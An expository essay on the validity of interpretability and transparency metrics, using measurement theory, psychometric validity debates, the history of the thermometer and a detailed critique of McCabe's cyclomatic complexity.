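# Validity of interpretability and transparency metrics, judged by the history of software metrics

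## What separates a measurement from a proxy

In machine learning, interpretability research is the study of why an AI system produces the outputs it does. Most current systems are neural networks, which consist of millions or billions of numbers ("weights") that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the data. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so researchers have to recover them afterwards. Their methods produce explanations such as a list of the input words that most influenced a decision, or a verbal label for one unit inside the network. Researchers score these explanations to compare methods. Companies and standards writers also want scores for how well people can understand a system and how openly its developer describes it.

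The phrase "interpretability score" covers three attributes. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour or computation. Understandability is how well a person can understand the model or the explanation. Disclosure is how much the developer makes public. Any of them can be high while the others are low. An explanation can be easy to follow but wrong about the model, and a complete printout of the weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to readers. A developer can also publish hundreds of pages about a network that nobody, including the developer, understands.

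Software engineers have scored the complexity of code since the 1970s, and they widely adopted one score, cyclomatic complexity, before anyone had validated it. Psychologists have scored things that nobody can observe directly for even longer, and much of the vocabulary for judging scores comes from them.

### Attributes and their stand-ins

A measurement describes an attribute of an entity, such as the height of a child. Tempero and Ralph (2026), in *Making Software Metrics Useful*, ask anyone who discusses a software metric to name both, as in "the complexity of a method" or "the size of a system". Some attributes can be counted, such as the number of decision points in a function, but nobody can directly observe others, such as complexity or understandability. Attributes of the second kind are called constructs, and researchers infer them from indicators, observable quantities that each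 give partial evidence about the construct.

A proxy is a quantity that someone uses in place of the target attribute because the two correlate. The proxy can then change when the target does not. *Teaching Software Metrology* (Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues, 2024) mentions the stars that users award to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Some researchers take the star count as a measure of a project's quality. But stars also follow popularity, and a good publicity campaign would raise the count without any change to the code. Star counts are an indicator of quality in a study that considers them alongside defect records and expert reviews, but a proxy in a study that uses them alone and labels them "quality".

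### The representation condition

The representational theory of measurement, which David Krantz and colleagues set out in 1971, supplies a formal test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* calls it the most influential mathematical theory of measurement to date. Its central idea is that measuring means mapping relations among things onto relations among numbers. For a simple ordering, take a set of entities and an attribute X, and suppose that people can compare the entities directly with respect to X. A scoring rule m represents X only if, for every pair of entities a and b:

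a is at least as X as b if and only if m(a) ≥ m(b).

The representation condition requires that one program score at least as high as another if and only if it is at least as complex. Both directions are necessary. A rule that gives every program a score of 7 never ranks a more complex program below a simpler one, so it satisfies one direction, but it does not measure complexity. In *When a software measure is not a measure* (1992), the software researcher Norman Fenton criticised earlier work for requiring only that direction. Once he added the converse, the metrics in that work, including cyclomatic complexity, no longer counted as measures of the ordering of programs it had proposed.

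If a single number satisfies the condition, any two entities must also be comparable, because of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. If competent programmers look at one program with deeply nested conditions and another with tangled data flow, and decline to call either at least as complex as the other, then no single number can represent what they mean by complexity. Fenton concluded in the same paper that no single real-valued measure captures an intuitive notion of program complexity. Fenton (1995), in *Software Measurement*, called the search for a general complexity measure "doomed to failure", but held that specific attributes of complexity can be measured. A general "interpretability" score may have the same problem. If one explanation is a single sentence that leaves out an exception, and another is complete but runs to three pages, many readers would refuse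 to say which is more interpretable.

A score that fails the condition is not a measurement of an attribute, even if it correlates with that attribute. Tempero and Ralph imagine someone who notices that gardens with rocks tend to be harder to manage and decides to measure garden quality by counting rocks. The tendency may be real, but the condition requires that of any two gardens, the one with fewer rocks is better, which is plainly false.

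The test presupposes that things can be compared directly, without a metric. As Tempero and Ralph note, a carpenter cutting a floorboard to fit a gap can lay the board over the gap and mark it. Software rarely permits direct comparison, which is why people want a metric in the first place. But if nobody can compare two functions for complexity without a metric, nobody can check the metric against that comparison. People can still judge some pairs confidently, so the test is better at refuting scores than at confirming them. One clear pair in the wrong order counts heavily against a score, while agreement on the easy pairs doesn't show that the score orders the hard ones correctly.

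### Which arithmetic a score allows

Even when a score ranks things correctly, very little arithmetic on it may be meaningful. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four types by how much their numbers can be changed without losing information about the things they represent.

| Scale | What the numbers convey | Relabelling that loses nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Membership of a class | Any one-to-one substitution | Codes for types of explanation |
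| Ordinal | Order | Any increasing function | Mohs scale of mineral hardness |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | All of this, and ratios | Multiplying by a positive number | Length in metres |

Sixty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as thirty, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The corresponding mistake with interpretability scores is usually to average ratings that convey only order. Suppose two people rate the clarity of two explanations from 1 to 5. Explanation A gets a 1 and a 5, and explanation B gets a 2 and a 3. A averages 3 and B averages 2.5, so A looks clearer. But if the ratings convey only order, any other numbers in the same order would work as well. If 1 stays the same and 2, 3 and 5 become 4, 5 and 6, A averages 3.5 and B averages 4.5, so B looks clearer even though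 the raters' judgments haven't changed.

Software researchers have drawn strict rules from examples of this sort. One proposed rule, listed by Briand, El Emam and Morasca in *On the application of measurement theory in software engineering*, bans parametric statistics, such as comparisons of means, for any measure below the interval level. Many psychometricians find such bans too strict, because a sum over many varied test items usually tracks the underlying attribute closely, even when nobody can show that the steps on each item are equal. That defence is reasonable for a long questionnaire, but it doesn't apply to a comparison based on two ratings per explanation. A researcher can always check whether a ranking stays the same when the labels are changed but their order is kept.

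### Reliability, validity and null models

Every score also contains error. Ralph and colleagues write the observed score as X = T + e_r + e_s, where T is the true value, e_r is random error and e_s is systematic error. In their example, a coach times runs with a stopwatch. The coach presses the button a little early or late on each run, which is random error. If the coach always stands halfway down the track, the viewing angle makes the coach start the watch late and stop it early, so every time is too short, which is systematic error. Averaging many runs removes the random error but not the systematic error.

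Reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements agree. Researchers check it across raters, sessions, or different methods of measuring the same property. Computer scientists tend to assume their instruments are reliable, because software normally gives the same answer when run twice on the same input. Ralph and colleagues point out that this fails for any procedure that includes a language model with nondeterministic output. Scores also vary with the choice of test inputs. Mechanistic Validity, a website that applies measurement theory to research on the insides of neural networks, uses a standard formula to estimate how much extra data helps. If r is the current reliability, the share of variance in the scores that reflects true differences, then n times as many test inputs give a reliability of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). A score with a reliability of 0.6 on 50 inputs should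 reach 0.75 on 100.

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, as GitHub stars do. A valid score measures the intended construct, and several kinds of evidence can support its validity. Content validity means that the indicators cover all sides of the construct. Convergent validity means that the score agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity means that it agrees less with measures of different constructs. Predictive validity means that the score predicts an outcome the construct should affect. For instance, if a score measures how understandable explanations are, people who receive high-scoring explanations should make fewer mistakes with the system.

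Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, use an invented example to show how correlations can support the claim that a test measures a particular trait. A questionnaire correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If the questionnaire is used only to predict sweating, this figure needs no interpretation. The claim that it measures proneness to anxiety does, because it might equally measure academic ambition. The questionnaire also correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The positive correlations are what one would expect if it measured proneness to anxiety, and the near-zero ones make ambition an unlikely explanation.

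Ralph and colleagues' rule of thumb for larger sets of indicators is that the weakest correlation between two indicators of the same construct should exceed the strongest correlation between indicators of different constructs. They also warn against padding a set with near-duplicates. Four rewordings of "I like my job" will correlate strongly, as will five ways of counting lines of code, but neither set gives any evidence about a wider construct.

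Analyzing the scoring rule is sometimes enough to expose a problem. Psychologists in the 1950s measured "empathy" by having a judge briefly observe a stranger and then predict the stranger's answers to a questionnaire. Cronbach and Meehl report a mathematical argument that the scores depend on several attributes of the judge that affect how the judge sees anyone, so a high score was no evidence of skill at reading a particular person. Tests in which people predict an AI model's output have the same structure and need to be checked for the same fault.

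Machine learning researchers can test a metric on a null model, a comparison case that lacks the property in question and should therefore score low, such as a network with random weights. Psychology mostly lacks this check because it has no equivalent of an untrained network. In a hypothetical example from Mechanistic Validity, a method scores 0.48 on a trained model, 0.38 when random directions replace the model's own internal activity, and 0.33 on the same network before training. The result to report is then an advantage of 0.10 over random directions and 0.15 over the untrained network, which is much less impressive than 0.48. The site also cites work by Hewitt and Liang (2019) on probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property out of a network's activity. A probe might identify grammatical categories with 90% accuracy and still reach 85% when the labels are arbitrary.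 Most of the 90% would then reflect the probe's own ability to learn.

### Indicators that reflect and indicators that add up

Agreement among indicators is good evidence only if we assume a reflective model, in which the construct causes the indicators. For example, a person's job satisfaction affects their answers to ten different questions, so the answers should correlate, and we estimate satisfaction from what they share. Tempero and Ralph want to treat complexity the same way. Cyclomatic complexity would be one indicator, alongside nesting depth and the complexity of conditions, and a statistical method such as factor analysis would combine them.

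In a formative model, the arrows run from the components to the total they make up. Ralph and colleagues give the example of a bug-finding tool's quality, which might consist of accuracy, efficiency and usability. A tool can be accurate but slow, so low correlations between the components are not a defect, and the usual tests of convergent and discriminant validity are much less useful.

An index of disclosure is formative in this sense. A company that publishes its energy use won't necessarily publish its training data, and the total depends on which items the designers include and how they weight them. A reader can question those choices, but the weights can't be inaccurate, because there is no underlying quantity for them to match. A reflective model is more plausible for understandability, because a person who has grasped an explanation should do better on several different tasks. This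 is a hypothesis, though, and low correlations between scores on those tasks could refute it.

### The dispute over validity

Psychologists disagree about what validity is, and this affects which evidence should count. Under a strict reading of the representational theory, the numbers assigned to entities must preserve the observed relations between them, and Fenton made a similar argument about software. The standard objection is that the theory requires observations nobody has. For example, people need intelligence tests because they can't simply see which of two candidates is more intelligent.

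Cronbach and Meehl started instead from constructs, which they said get their meaning from a "nomological network", the set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. Researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking whether they come true. If they do, researchers keep using the construct, but it is never proven correct. Cronbach and Meehl wanted an estimate of the degree of validity rather than a verdict of "valid" or "not valid", and they showed how to bound it. If a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, then at least 16% of the test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. Few psychologists have followed this programme through. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, concludes that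 the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. On this view, the same faithfulness score could be valid for choosing between two methods in a laboratory but invalid for certifying a system that decides on loans. This seems right about how scores cause harm, but it makes validity depend on so many considerations, including ethical ones, that it is hard to say when anyone has established it. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, adds that Messick's account gives little help with the prior question of what the construct is.

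*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) reduces validity to two conditions: the attribute exists, and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Suppose an understandability score correlates with everything it should, but only because short explanations score well and also happen to be easier to follow. The score could look valid if researchers checked only a small network of correlations. Borsboom and colleagues would call it invalid because it responds only to length. They would have researchers study the process that produces the score, whereas Cronbach and Meehl would look for further correlations, including ones with length held constant.

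Freiesleben, writing about tests of abilities such as reasoning in language models, finds the causal view too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, and interpretability research has so far isolated mechanisms mainly for narrow behaviours. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network. Which view suits interpretability scores probably depends on the attribute. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a neural network that researchers can inspect and alter. They can change the computation, keep the explanation the same, and see whether the score falls, so the causal condition is unusually testable. Understandability is a state of human minds, so measuring it raises the same difficulties as measurement in psychology. Disclosure depends on public documents that anyone can check, but the total score exists only once someone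 has chosen the items, so it makes little sense to ask whether the total causes them.

A pragmatist will reply that a manager deciding which of a thousand explanations to send for expensive human review only needs a score that picks out the bad ones more often than chance, and that a well-calibrated proxy provides one. Cronbach and Meehl accept the principle, noting that an employer with no interest in whether workers can manipulate blocks may rightly care about a block test that predicts job performance. Ralph and colleagues object that usefulness must itself be measured, and that the pragmatist assumes a valid measure of it without supplying one. This objection is weak when the decision is narrow and its outcome visible, since the manager can count the bad explanations that the review finds, but it is stronger when the outcome is remote or vague. A calibration also covers only the conditions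 in which it was carried out, and a new type of model, or a developer who has begun to optimize for the score, may break it without any sign in the scores.

### How the thermometer became a measuring instrument

All these tests seem to need a standard to check the score against, and faithfulness and understandability have no agreed standard. Temperature once lacked one too. The philosopher Hasok Chang reconstructs the history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and NYU lecture notes of the same title reproduce the main tables.

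In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked thermometers by his own standard, according to NYU's notes on Chang's first chapter. Agreeing on fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water, solved part of the problem, but the instruments still differed between those points. When a mercury thermometer showed 50 degrees, one filled with alcohol showed 44 and one filled with water showed 26. To find out which fluid expands evenly with temperature, investigators would have had to plot its volume against the true temperature, which nobody knew. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. An investigator uses a law, X = f(Y), to infer an unobservable quantity X from an observable quantity Y, but cannot test the law without already knowing X.

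In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to determine which thermometer fluid was most accurate by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature the mixture should have. On a scale with 80 degrees between freezing and boiling, a mixture that should have been at 40.0 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on one filled with alcohol and 19.2 on one filled with water. De Luc concluded that mercury was the most accurate. But his calculation assumed that each further degree takes the same amount of heat, and John Dalton, who had a different theory of heat, rejected that assumption. The experiment could not settle the question because its result depended on the theory of heat used in the calculation.

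In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. A real quantity has only one value in a given situation, so thermometers of the same type must at least agree with each other. Regnault called this comparability. Mercury thermometers failed the test. When an air thermometer showed 350 degrees, mercury in crystal glass showed 360.5 and mercury in ordinary glass showed 354. Air thermometers passed, since two of them, filled with air at different densities, stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees. Regnault used air for high temperatures from then on.

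Passing Regnault's comparability test did not prove that air thermometers show the true temperature. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes comparability as a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity at all. If two types of thermometer had each passed the test but contradicted each other, the test would have offered no way to choose between them. Regnault's own apparatus also contained a mercury thermometer, which was tolerable only because its errors had little effect at that point in the design.

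The thermometer became a measuring instrument gradually. Cronbach and Meehl, who use it as a model of validation, list what the mercury column had in its favour: it agreed roughly with the sensation of heat, different observers read it alike, and it made other regularities sharper, such as the melting points of samples of one material. Later the kinetic theory explained why heat makes mercury expand. By then people could use a thermometer to correct their sense of hot and cold, which had been the original standard. Chang calls such a process epistemic iteration: investigators start from a crude standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to revise the first.

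An interpretability score can therefore become a measurement without an independent standard, but researchers still have to test it. They can easily apply Regnault's check by computing the same score with different random seeds, test inputs and equally defensible settings, and seeing whether the values agree. Agreement between scores that share a design is weaker evidence, because they may also share a bias. The final step for temperature was a theory of what heat is, and nobody seems to have a comparable theory for understandability, at least.

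### Questions to put to every score

Tempero and Ralph make four demands of any new software metric. Its author should separate the construct from the quantity that the metric computes, show that the representation condition holds, argue why the metric ought to correlate with the construct, and produce the correlations. With null models and Regnault's test added, their demands become a set of questions for any score of interpretability or transparency:

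1. Which attribute of which entity does the name of the score refer to, and what quantity does the procedure compute?
2. Are there clear cases that the score puts in the wrong order?
3. Would the ranking survive a change of labels that the scale permits?
4. Do other raters, other test inputs and equally defensible settings give the same result?
5. Does the score agree more closely with other measures of the same attribute than with measures of something simpler, such as length or size?
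6. What does a null model score?
7. Does the score predict an outcome that the attribute should affect, in the setting where someone means to use it?
8. Could a person raise the score and leave the attribute where it was?

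## Cyclomatic complexity, 1976 to today

Programs are divided into modules, also called functions or subroutines. In the 1970s some companies limited the length of modules to keep them manageable. IBM allowed 50 lines, and TRW, an engineering company, allowed two pages. In *A Complexity Measure* (1976), Thomas McCabe, who worked at the US National Security Agency, argued that such limits are inadequate. He imagined a 50-line program with 25 "if" statements in a row. Each can go two ways, so there could be up to 2^25 routes through the program, about 33.5 million, and programmers would probably test only a small percentage of them. McCabe wanted a number he could use to identify modules that are hard to test or maintain, and he based it on the routes through the code.

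### How to calculate it

The calculation starts from a control-flow graph. Each node is a block of code that the computer runs straight through, and each edge is a possible step from one block to another. The graph has one entry and one exit. Take a short function that adds up delivery charges:

```
function charge(distances, weight, member):
    total = 0
    for each d in distances:
        if d > 100 and not member:
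            total = total + 5
        total = total + weight
    return total
```

Its graph has seven nodes. A sets the total to 0, B checks whether any distance is left, C tests whether d is over 100, D tests whether the customer is a non-member, E adds 5, F adds the weight, and G returns the total. Nine edges connect them: A→B, B→C, B→G, C→D, C→F, D→E, D→F, E→F and F→B. McCabe's formula is

v = e − n + 2p

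where e counts the edges and n counts the nodes. The p stands for how many separate graphs there are, which is 1 for a single function. Here v = 9 − 7 + 2 = 4.

The 4 is the size of a basis, a smallest set of paths from which one can make every other path by addition and subtraction. McCabe counted a basis because a function with a loop can have infinitely many paths, since the loop can repeat any number of times. For the delivery function, one basis is ABG, ABCFBG, ABCDFBG and ABCDEFBG. Adding paths means adding the number of times they use each edge, and subtraction works the same way. For example, the path ABCFBCDFBG, which goes round the loop twice, uses the edges of ABCFBG plus those of ABCDFBG minus those of ABG. A theorem of graph theory gives the size of the basis as e − n + 1 for a graph in which every node can be reached from every other. McCabe met that condition by imagining an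 extra edge from the exit back to the entry, which makes the formula e − n + 2 when e counts only the original edges.

One can find v by counting decisions, without drawing the graph. Every node except the exit has one edge leading out of it, or two if it is a decision. With d decisions the graph has e = (n − 1) + d edges, so v = d + 1. The delivery function has three decisions (one in the loop and two in the "if"), so v is again 4. McCabe counted both halves of "d > 100 and not member" because the programmer could have written one "if" inside another. By the same reasoning, a statement that chooses among N cases adds N − 1 to v.

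McCabe recommended an upper limit of 10 for a module's cyclomatic complexity, which he called "reasonable, but not magical". Programmers on his projects had to calculate the complexity as they wrote, and when it exceeded 10 they had to move part of the module into subfunctions or rewrite the module. He exempted large case statements, for which the limit seemed unreasonable.

McCabe's evidence that cyclomatic complexity (v) is higher in troublesome code was anecdotal. A project team gave him a tape with 24 subroutines from a real-time graphics system, and he found values of v as high as 64. The team then told him it had chosen these subroutines because they were troublesome, and its ranking of them by reliability correlated closely with his ranking by v. He reported no correlation coefficient, and the tape held no trouble-free subroutines for comparison.

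### What the count leaves out

By 1988 the metric was in best-selling textbooks, and few people had questioned it. Shepperd (1988), in *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric*, collected the objections. One is that all code without decisions scores 1, whether it is a single assignment or a thousand lines of dense arithmetic. Wilfred Hansen had tried to fix this by reporting cyclomatic complexity together with a count of operators. But if one program has more decisions and the other has more operators, this pair of numbers doesn't determine which is more complex.

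Nesting does not affect v either. McCabe's 25 "if" statements in a row have a v of 26. If each one sits inside the one before, with no "else" branches, v is still 26. The nested program has only 26 routes to test instead of 33.5 million, but a reader of its innermost line has to keep 25 conditions in mind.

The rules for turning code into a graph are also ambiguous. If the compound condition in the delivery function counts as one decision, v is 3 instead of 4. For a case statement with 16 cases, McCabe's rule adds 15 to v. Hansen proposed adding 1, because such statements are easier to read than the equivalent chain of "ifs", and other researchers proposed adding the logarithm of the number of cases, which is 4 in base 2. Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues point out in *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC* that different tools report different values of v because they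 count different constructs.

Some of these objections depend on what v is for. An "if" with an "else" branch scores the same as an "if" without one. Shepperd considered this a serious fault only if v is meant to measure how hard code is to understand, because the number of basis paths, and perhaps the difficulty of testing, stays the same. He criticized v more strongly for how it treats program structure, since jumping into and out of loops, which most programmers regard as bad practice, can leave v unchanged. W. M. Evangelist had checked 26 well-known rules of good programming style and found that only two always lower v.

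### Splitting a function

Shepperd's most important theoretical objection concerned how v changes when a programmer divides a program into parts. Suppose one function contains 11 decisions, so its v is 12, which is over the limit. If the programmer moves six of the decisions into a new function, the two functions score 7 and 6, and both pass. The program still makes the same 11 decisions, but its total v has risen to 13 because each function adds its own "plus one". In general, D decisions in k functions give a total of D + k.

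A program's total cyclomatic complexity can fall when splitting it into functions removes duplicate code. If a fragment with d decisions appears u times, and the programmer replaces every copy with a call to one new function, the total changes by 1 − d(u − 1). For a fragment with three decisions that appears twice, the total falls by 2. For a fragment with no decisions, it rises by 1, however many copies are replaced. A programmer guided by the total would therefore create new functions only to remove repeated decisions. Shepperd thought this unacceptable for a general model of complexity.

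Neither the total nor the highest score shows whether a split has made the program simpler. Suppose the six decisions check whether an address is valid, and a reader can understand the new function without looking at the rest. The program has become simpler, even though the total has risen. Now suppose the programmer instead cuts the function in the middle, calls the second half "part2" and passes it all the variables. The program is no simpler, because a reader has to follow the same logic in two places, yet the highest score has fallen from 12 to 7. The numbers are identical in both cases, so v can't distinguish the useful split from the cosmetic one.

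A limit on v therefore encourages cosmetic splitting, which takes less thought than finding a sensible subfunction and satisfies the limit just as well. Shape of Code's *McCabe's cyclomatic complexity and accounting fraud* gives an example of four "if-else" statements in a row. As one function they score 5. With each statement in its own function, the main function scores 1 and the other four score 2 each. The program has 16 paths in both versions. The post compares this to accounting fraud because the missing complexity is now in the relationship between the functions, which a single function's score doesn't cover.

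The comparison is a little unfair to McCabe, who wanted programmers to divide functions that scored over 10. If they find real subfunctions, a lower score is the intended result. But as a reader, Michael Tempest, wrote in reply to the blog post, programmers can extract code well or badly, and v doesn't show which they have done.

### Weyuker's nine properties

These objections rest on particular examples. Weyuker (1988), in *Evaluating software complexity measures*, took a more systematic approach and proposed nine properties that a measure of code complexity should have. The table lists them in simplified wording, with the results for v from Beyer and Häring (2014), *A Formal Evaluation of DepDegree Based on Weyuker's Properties*.

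| | Property | Does v have it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some two programs have different scores | Yes |
| 2 | Only finitely many programs share any one score | No |
| 3 | Some two different programs have the same score | Yes |
| 4 | Some two programs do the same job but have different scores | Yes |
| 5 | Adding code before or after a program never lowers its score | Yes |
| 6 | Some two programs have equal scores, but unequal ones after the same code is added to both | No |
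| 7 | Changing the order of the statements in some program changes its score | No |
| 8 | Renaming things in a program leaves its score unchanged | Yes |
| 9 | Some two programs score more when joined than the sum of their separate scores | No |

All four failures occur because *v* is the number of decisions plus one. Infinitely many straight-line programs score 1, so *v* lacks property 2. Reordering statements doesn't change the number of decisions, and adding the same code to two programs raises both scores by the same amount. *v* lacks property 9 because a program with *a* decisions scores *a* + 1 and one with *b* decisions scores *b* + 1, but the two joined end to end score *a* + *b* + 1, which is always one less than the sum of their separate scores.

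The failures on properties 6, 7 and 9 are the most informative, because they concern how the parts of a program interact. If the second half of a function uses a variable that the first half may or may not have changed, the whole is harder to follow than the two halves separately, but v does not measure this added difficulty. A count of statements fails the same three properties. Weyuker also examined Halstead's effort measure, which counts operators and operands, and a measure based on the flow of data. None of the four measures had all nine properties.

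Cherniavsky and Smith (1991), in *On Weyuker's axioms for software complexity measures*, constructed a measure that has all nine of Weyuker's properties but no practical use. They concluded that the properties are necessary but not sufficient. Fenton called their criticism invalid, though he found a problem with the list himself. If the list was only meant as a set of minimum requirements, as Beyer and Häring read it, he seems right that a useless measure with all nine properties is a weak objection to it.

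It is less clear which attribute the properties are requirements for. Property 5 makes sense if complexity means size, since adding code can't make a program smaller. It is much less plausible if complexity means difficulty of understanding, because extra lines sometimes make earlier ones clearer, for instance by showing what a variable was for. Properties 6 and 7 make sense for difficulty of understanding, but a measure of size needn't satisfy them. The list works best if complexity is a single attribute with all these features, and Fenton had argued that it isn't.

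Some critics, following Horst Zuse, went further and claimed that no measure could satisfy the whole list. Beyer and Häring offered a counterexample, DepDegree, which counts how many earlier assignments each statement depends on. But to show that it satisfies property 2, they had to exclude programs in which no data passes between the statements of a block, which are exactly the programs that would violate that property.

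Shepperd had made a more basic complaint about Ronald Prather's earlier list of axioms. He said the list rested on intuition alone and had no connection with anything observable in software development.

### What v does measure

*Key Software Metrics* describes v as the number of linearly independent paths through the control-flow graph, which is an exact count, however well or poorly it measures complexity.

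McCabe recommended that testers try at least v independent paths, and he had programmers draw the graph and list the paths they had tested. When the list was shorter than v, they often found several paths they had overlooked. A short list could also mean that a decision was redundant. Suppose a function makes two decisions in a row, so that v is 3, but the second always goes the same way as the first. Only two paths can ever run, and the programmer can remove the second decision.

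The metric v is much weaker as an estimate of the total work of testing. It is the minimum number of paths to test, and McCabe warned that there are often more. R. A. Humphreys, as Shepperd reports, gave the example of replacing a long chain of "ifs" with a decision table, in which the program looks up what to do. This lowers v substantially, but the same boundary conditions still need testing.

A team can safely use cyclomatic complexity to say that a function has seven independent paths and needs at least seven tests to cover them. To say that the function is hard to understand or likely to contain errors, the team needs evidence from programmers and defect records.

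### The evidence up to 1988

The early papers offered little evidence of this kind. McCabe wrote that he had designed v to conform to "our intuitive notion of complexity", and several people who modified it also relied on intuition. Shepperd objected that if intuition is reliable, nobody needs a metric, and if it isn't, it can't validate one. This is too strong, since intuition can still refute a metric that misorders two programs when one is clearly more complex. But most of the examples in this literature were pairs that an author had made up to support a new counting rule.

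Shepperd then tabulated the studies that had correlated v with errors, development time, programmers' recall of code, or lines of code. In these studies, v was an erratic predictor of errors, time and recall. Davis, for example, reported both a negative and a positive correlation. The best result for errors came from Henry, Kafura and Harris, who found a strong correlation in 165 procedures of the Unix operating system, but they seem to have left out every procedure without errors.

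The table shows most clearly that v correlates strongly with lines of code, which McCabe had rejected as inadequate. In more than a third of the studies, lines of code predicted the outcome better than v did. This makes a correlation between v and errors hard to interpret, because longer functions have both more decisions and more places for an error to occur.

Shepperd also had doubts about the correlations themselves. Most functions have few or no errors and a handful have many, so a few extreme cases can produce a high coefficient. Many of the controlled experiments used programs of under 300 lines. Programmers with similar backgrounds can differ in ability by as much as 25 to 1, so differences between people easily outweigh differences between programs.

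Victor Basili and Barry Perricone found that modules with a high v had fewer errors per thousand lines, the opposite of what we would expect if decisions make code error-prone. They had divided the number of errors in each module by its length because large modules contain more errors. Shen and colleagues later obtained a similar result. Suppose a simple module has 50 lines and one error, and a complex one has 400 lines and four errors. The complex module has more errors, but only 10 per thousand lines, compared with 20 for the simple one.

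This doesn't show that decisions make code safer. Shepperd noted that error density and module size do not appear to be independent, so dividing by length may not remove the effect of size. Error density is also a questionable standard. According to *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement*, it may reflect how thoroughly people tested the code more than how good the code is, and several Hewlett-Packard systems with no recorded defects after release turned out to be ones nobody had used. Still, Basili and Perricone's result is the opposite of what we would expect if v identified error-prone code of a given length.

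Shepperd concluded that for a significant class of software, v is "no more than a proxy for" lines of code. He suggested that v and length would rise together in an operating system, where decisions occur throughout the code, but would be much less closely related in numerical software, which has long stretches of plain calculation. This difference might explain some of the erratic results, though none of the studies had tested it. Later researchers tried to separate v from length by controlling for size statistically.

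### How closely v follows length

Many later studies supported Shepperd's view that v is linked to program length. Jay and colleagues (2009) examined about 2,200 open-source projects and claimed a stable linear relation between v and lines of code. If they were right, v adds almost no information to a line count.

Landman and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale. They reviewed 33 earlier papers and collected 17.6 million Java methods (the equivalent of functions) and 6.3 million C functions. They measured the relation by R², the share of the variation in v explained by a straight-line fit on length. Most of the earlier papers had reported values above 0.5, and several 0.9 or more. Landman and colleagues found 0.40 for Java and 0.44 for C.

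They then repeated the calculation using earlier researchers' methods. In the table, "with logs" means they first took the logarithm of both quantities.

| Unit of comparison | Java | C | Java, with logs | C, with logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single functions | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Whole files | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Files, counting only lines inside functions | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

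Adding up the scores in a file raises the correlation because files differ in how many functions they contain. Suppose each function is either 5 or 15 lines long and has a v of either 1 or 5, independently of its length. A file with two such functions will have about 20 lines and a total v of about 6, and a file with 50 will have about 500 lines and a total of about 150. The correlation is nearly perfect across files, although it is zero for single functions. Whole files in C are the one exception in the table because they contain very different amounts of code outside any function, which adds to their length but not to v.

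Averaging can raise a correlation even more. According to Landman and colleagues' review, Basili and Perricone found no correlation between length and v in single modules, but when they sorted the modules into five groups by length and averaged v within each group, the five averages gave an R² of 0.94. Those averages provide very little information about any one module.

Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences, so an error by a factor of four counts the same for a small function as for a large one. Landman and colleagues took logs of the Java data and fitted the curve v = 10^(−0.28) × L^0.65, where v is cyclomatic complexity and L is the number of lines. It predicts a v of about 1 for a method of three lines and about 10 for a method of 100. If the short method really has a v of 4 and the long one a v of 40, the errors are 3 and 30, but they are equal on the logarithmic scale. Large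 errors on long methods, which lower the ordinary R², therefore count for much less. The relationship is also curved in the original units, where doubling the length raises the predicted v by only 57%.

Jay and colleagues compared whole files and took logs, which gave R² values between 0.73 and 0.83 for three languages. When they fitted the line with a median-based method, which reduces the influence of scattered points, the values rose to between 0.87 and 0.97. Landman and colleagues declined to use this method because it is meant for data with random measurement errors. Counts of lines or decisions have no such errors, so the scatter reflects real differences between functions.

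The choice of counting rule, by contrast, hardly matters here. When Landman and colleagues stopped counting "and" and "or" as decisions, v changed for 1.3 million Java methods, but R² rose only from 0.40 to 0.41.

Landman and colleagues concluded that v is not redundant and supported its continued use alongside lines of code. This is convincing for long functions, because v ranges from 1 to about 40 in Java methods of 100 lines, leaving out rare exceptions, and so cannot be worked out from length. But half of the Java methods had three lines or fewer, which leaves almost no room for v to vary, and Landman and colleagues agree that it adds nothing there. They also accept that v summed over a large unit of code mostly measures size. Shepperd's description of v as a proxy for length is therefore right for very short functions and for totals, but not for the long functions that a limit of 10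 is meant to catch.

But v could differ from length without measuring complexity. Landman and colleagues read ten Java methods and ten C functions, chosen at random from the longest, and found that software had clearly generated five of the Java methods and four of the C functions. A high v in such code may not matter if people never read or edit it. To show that v measures difficulty, a study would have to find that, among functions of the same length, those with a higher v give programmers more trouble. A moderate correlation between v and length makes that possible but isn't evidence for it.

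### Why the metric spread

The metric was well established by the time the critics had made their case. It had appeared when programmers were already concerned with control flow, because the structured programming movement of the early 1970s had urged them to replace arbitrary jumps with a few standard constructs. It was also quick to compute. McCabe's own tool could process a year's worth of one programmer's Fortran in about 20 minutes, and a modern tool need only count keywords such as "if" and "while". A study of how well people understand the same code would take weeks and cost far more.

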